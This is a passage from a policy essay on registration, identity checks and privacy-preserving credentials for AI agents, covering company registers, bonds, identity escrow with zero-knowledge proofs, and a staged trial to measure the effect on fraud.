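The proposal is also unfinished. Blycha and colleagues still have to work out what happens if two companies' checking software colludes or the system's operator is malicious. They are running a simulation to measure how much harm the system prevents, but haven't reported results. A government that adopted the system would also depend, at least at first, on Nooriam, the company that developed its protocols, to specify and certify them.

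### Registering only the companies

A register of companies would need far fewer entries than a register of agents, and most of the companies on it would have a business to lose. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares agent registration with company registration, which gives anyone with a claim a name and address for legal papers, so they don't have to track down the shareholders. Similarly, someone harmed by a travel company's agent could take their claim to the company first.

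Hadfield thinks private registers aren't enough because they can only manage relations among their own members, and a pensioner deceived by an agent has probably never joined one. Hadfield would require counterparties to check an agent's registration, just as employers can face penalties for failing to check that a new employee is allowed to work. Withdrawing the registration would then quickly cut the agent off from business.

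Maarten Herbosch argues that the law on compensating victims needs only targeted refinements, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. He may be right about who should pay, but victims still have to find out whom to sue. A basic company register would help them do so under almost any liability rule. It would do little about someone who runs an open-weight model himself, or a fraudster who registers a shell company.

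### Requiring identity for risky actions

People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a similar approach for agents, with stricter checks before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or makes biological materials. Their proposals drew on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry.

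This design's main advantage is that it also reaches fraudsters who run their own models, since they still need somewhere to receive the money. Banks already answer to regulators, so a government wouldn't have to recruit millions of websites as enforcers. A bank or messaging company could also apply the check to an action, regardless of who or what performs it. For example, if anyone who sends 10,000 identical messages must prove who they are, the company doesn't have to work out whether the sender is an agent.

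Email would be harder to cover than payments because it has no single gatekeeper. Broughel notes in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* that a handful of companies now handle most inboxes and have learned to filter spam. They could filter bulk messages from unidentified senders more strictly. But if unidentified senders were limited to 1,000 messages a day, one sender could still send 100,000 through 100 accounts, so the limit would have to apply to each person rather than each account.

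This design also excludes fewer people. Suppose 20 million people use agents and 3 percent of them can't pass the identity check (both numbers are invented). A universal rule would stop 600,000 people from using their agents. If one user in ten wants an agent to take a risky action, a rule covering only those actions would affect about 60,000, and many of them could still perform the action themselves.

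Rules for payments may displace misuse, though. Hadfield and colleagues warn that very strict limits could drive agents to cryptocurrencies, where payments are irreversible and have no built-in identity check. A payment rule would barely affect hackers until they tried to collect the money. A government would also have to resist adding ordinary activities to the list of risky ones, or the rule would slowly become universal registration.

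### Rewarding companies that register

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers of registration and uses legal protection to attract companies:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records what the agent is for, who runs it, what data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, the company gets legal protections.
- Full registration adds a surety bond, a guarantee of money to pay claims. It also requires a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read.

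Werbach draws on company law, under which investors normally risk only the money they put in. A similar limit on liability would give operators of agents a reason to register, and courts could remove the protection if operators abused it. He expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents. Insurers might then charge careless companies more, which would encourage safer agents without a government mandate.

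The bond could work well for ordinary mistakes. If an agent books a $600 hotel room by accident, a $20,000 bond easily covers the loss. But if an agent defrauds 100 people of $1,500 each, the same bond pays each of them only $200. Raising it to $150,000 would cover those victims but keep out many small companies. Limited liability also moves losses onto victims, and a company could use an agent to take risks it wouldn't take in its own name. More generous protection would attract more companies but make both problems worse.

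A proposed pilot in Delaware would give companies run by AI similar protection. The companies would have to meet capital requirements and tell counterparties that they were part of a test, according to a Fortune article (2026) that argues for the plan. Only companies that followed the rules would be protected, and criminal and consumer law would still apply in full.

None of this would attract criminals or reach an agent with no traceable owner. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describe how an agent might lose its owner, for example when its creator dies or disappears. By Broughel's account, their plan would require such an agent to hold capital and make companies liable for dealing with one that didn't. He objects that the costs would fall on those who comply, while agents using private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency could avoid the rules. He adds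 that financial rules have the same weakness but can still be worthwhile if they improve behaviour somewhat.

### Who would struggle to register?

Thousands of hobbyists already run open-source bots on their own machines, according to Broughel. A hobbyist whose bot searches for second-hand bicycles creates little risk and has no legal department to help him register. A rule that required registration only for risky actions would usually not apply to him.

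Open-source developers don't know who will run their software, so registering them as responsible for every copy would make little sense. Technical designs that tie an agent's identifier to its code could also create a new registration burden with every update. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the identifier from the agent's program code, so an agent updated weekly could need 52 identifiers a year, and users might have to register each one.

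The main obstacle for small firms is a cost that doesn't vary with size. If checks and paperwork cost $5,000 a year, a firm with $100,000 in revenue would spend 5 percent of it on registration, while a firm with $1 billion would spend only 0.0005 percent. A free basic registration with no audit would avoid most of this cost, and the size of a bond could depend on how much money an agent can move.

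Foreigners and people without electronic identity would need other ways to register. A shopkeeper in Kenya who wants her agent to order stock from Germany can't use an identity wallet that an EU country issues to its residents. Her bank could vouch for her, or a registered agent company could accept responsibility for her purchases. Governments could let their own residents register in person with paper documents. SIM registration showed how easily people without electronic identity lose service when there is only one way to register. Some people use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and they could lose access to sites that refused their agents.

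Large platforms may use registration as a reason to exclude agents they dislike. Tracy Chou's app Block Party let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet. Twitter then ended the app's free access, which led the startup to fail, according to *Consumer Agents* (2026). Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, sees the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity as a similar test of whether platforms or open standards will determine what agents may do.

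Making counterparties liable for unregistered agents could increase this power, because refusing an agent would be safer for them than admitting one. Broughel recalls Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department, starting in 2013, pressed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders. He thinks regulation through intermediaries is legitimate if a law openly specifies what they must refuse. An agent law should probably also require the largest platforms to admit qualifying agents and explain any refusal, as Senator Warner's draft bill would.

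### What a log of delegated tasks reveals

Agent records can show what someone wants and why, as well as what they did. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) contrasts visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find an affordable flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without her employer finding out. A log of that instruction would reveal her health, budget and plan to leave her job, although the airline needs to know only which seat she wants and whether she can pay.

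Flanagan is particularly worried about identifiers that let different services combine their records on a customer. If a pharmacy, a recruiter and a letting agency all see the same agent code, they can link a customer's illness to her job search and her new address, even if none of them has her name. Hadfield and colleagues suggest using pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which show each service a different code so that the services can't match their records by code. Each code is meant to work like a licence plate, revealing little until someone asks the registry who is behind the agent.

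If services had to contact the registry every time an agent arrived, the registry could still learn where each agent had been. Letting services check a signed credential on their own computers avoids this. Services should also record only the permission and the action, and delete both after a fixed period. The agent's user may want a fuller log for disputes, but she can keep that herself.

Age checks show how data can accumulate at one company. In American states that require websites to check visitors' ages, one provider serves more than 60 percent of the sites that run these checks, according to research cited in *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026). The provider often requires a face photograph, a government document and the name of the site the person is visiting.

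### Proving there is a person without giving the name

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, according to *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026). For example, Ana can prove that she knows a secret number without disclosing it. Suppose her secret is 7. She publishes 13, the remainder after dividing 2⁷ by 23, and a website tests her as follows:

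1. Ana picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder after dividing 2⁴ by 23, which is 16.
2. The website replies with a random number of its own, 3.
3. Ana multiplies her secret by 3 and adds her random number, which gives 25. She divides this by 11 and sends the remainder, 3. (In this system, powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so dividing by 11 doesn't affect the result.)
4. The website calculates 2³, which is 8. It also calculates 16 × 13³ and divides by 23, which leaves 8 too. The results match, so it accepts the proof.

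Ana's random number disguises her secret in the answer she sends. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges. With numbers this small, the website could find the 7 by trial and error, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

Similar but much longer calculations can prove facts about an identity document. An agent could use them like this:

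1. A government or bank checks Ana's identity and puts a signed credential in an app on her phone.
2. The app creates a different code for her agent on each website.
3. It encrypts her name so that two separate bodies, say a court and a privacy regulator, can decrypt it only by working together.
4. It proves that an approved issuer signed her credential, that the credential is still valid, that the encrypted name matches the one in it, and that she authorised this agent.
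5. The website checks the proof and keeps it with the encrypted name. It learns that a verified person is behind the agent, but not who she is.
6. If the agent commits fraud, police ask the two bodies to decrypt the name. They do so only if both find the request lawful.

Cryptographers call this kind of arrangement identity escrow and have studied it since at least the 1990s. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has built a national system for agents with a similar aim. The Ministry of Public Security knows the person but not the agent, while the State Information Center can link the agent to a pseudonym but not to a name. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that help run the system, but the paper acknowledges that the separation is institutional, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. Encryption wouldn't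 solve this if the same state controlled both bodies that could decrypt the name.

Under Porcelli's plan, an EU resident would show her government identity to one organisation, which would give her a limited number of anonymous tokens. Her agent could use one at each website, and nobody could ever link the token to her. This could limit spam without recording who visited which sites, but it would also prevent investigators from identifying the person behind an agent. Porcelli says the more advanced version, based on zero-knowledge proofs, can't be deployed yet.

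Neither approach stops people from lending or selling their credentials. The proof would still be valid, and a lawful request would reveal the seller's name, not the offender's. Idena, an earlier system for proving that users were human, had this problem when users' keys ended up for rent. As with phone numbers, limiting how many accounts each credential supports would raise the cost of abuse. If a credential rents for $30, 1,000 accounts cost $3,000 when each credential supports ten accounts and $30,000 when it supports only one.

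Lin and colleagues would also check the owner's biometrics before the agent could run. This makes a stolen credential harder to use, but an owner can still take money to pass the check for somebody else. Hiding owners' names may also make owners who do this harder to catch, because websites can't detect that the same person has accounts on hundreds of other sites.

A proof of identity, like a signature, stays valid even if someone hijacks the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that none of these methods can detect whether someone has manipulated an agent's reasoning.

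### A trial that could measure the effect

A government could test an identity rule for bulk messages by introducing it in stages. At first, messaging companies might have to block bulk messages to phone numbers ending in 0 unless the sender had proved their identity. Six months later, the rule might extend to numbers ending in 1 to 4. As with the staggered deadlines for Mexico's phone register, the last digit should divide people into very similar groups.

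Comparing the groups once wouldn't be enough, because fraudsters can also see the last digit. Suppose the rule protects half the population, each half previously suffered 1,000 frauds a month, and 300 of those frauds now move from protected to unprotected people. The protected half would suffer 700 and the other half 1,300, so the rule would appear to have prevented 46 percent of frauds even though the total hadn't changed.

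Protecting people in stages would help show whether fraud was being prevented or displaced. If 30 percent of frauds against protected people moved to everyone else, fraud against the unprotected would rise by only about 3 percent when a tenth of the population was protected, but by 30 percent when half was. If the frauds stopped instead, there would be no such rise. Researchers would still need to compare the country with similar ones, in case fraud was rising everywhere for another reason.

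To measure displacement, the trial should count all the money people lose to fraud, including losses through phone calls, email and apps that the rule doesn't cover. Bank records would be the best source because a survey would have to be very large. If 4 percent of people lose money to fraud each year, it would need about 36,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 3.6 percent.

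Accidents would need a separate measure, since they rarely begin with a bulk message. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that a companion to Senator Warner's agent bill would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. These reports could be useful, but a rise in their number might only mean that identifiers had made more incidents visible.

The government should publish what it will measure and what would count as success before the trial begins. It might, for example, keep the rule only if total losses fall by at least 5 percent and fewer than one honest sender in 1,000 is wrongly blocked. It should also track how often officials ask for names and what a rented identity costs. Before the planned launch of China's system, He and colleagues set a good precedent by publishing their evaluation questions, though an outside body would be a more convincing judge than people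 connected with the project.

Delaware's pilot would end after 30 months, which would be long enough for both stages of this trial and an independent analysis. The rule should lapse then unless the legislature votes to renew it. The law should also require that, if the rule lapses, everyone holding identity records from the trial delete them, except for records needed in open investigations.
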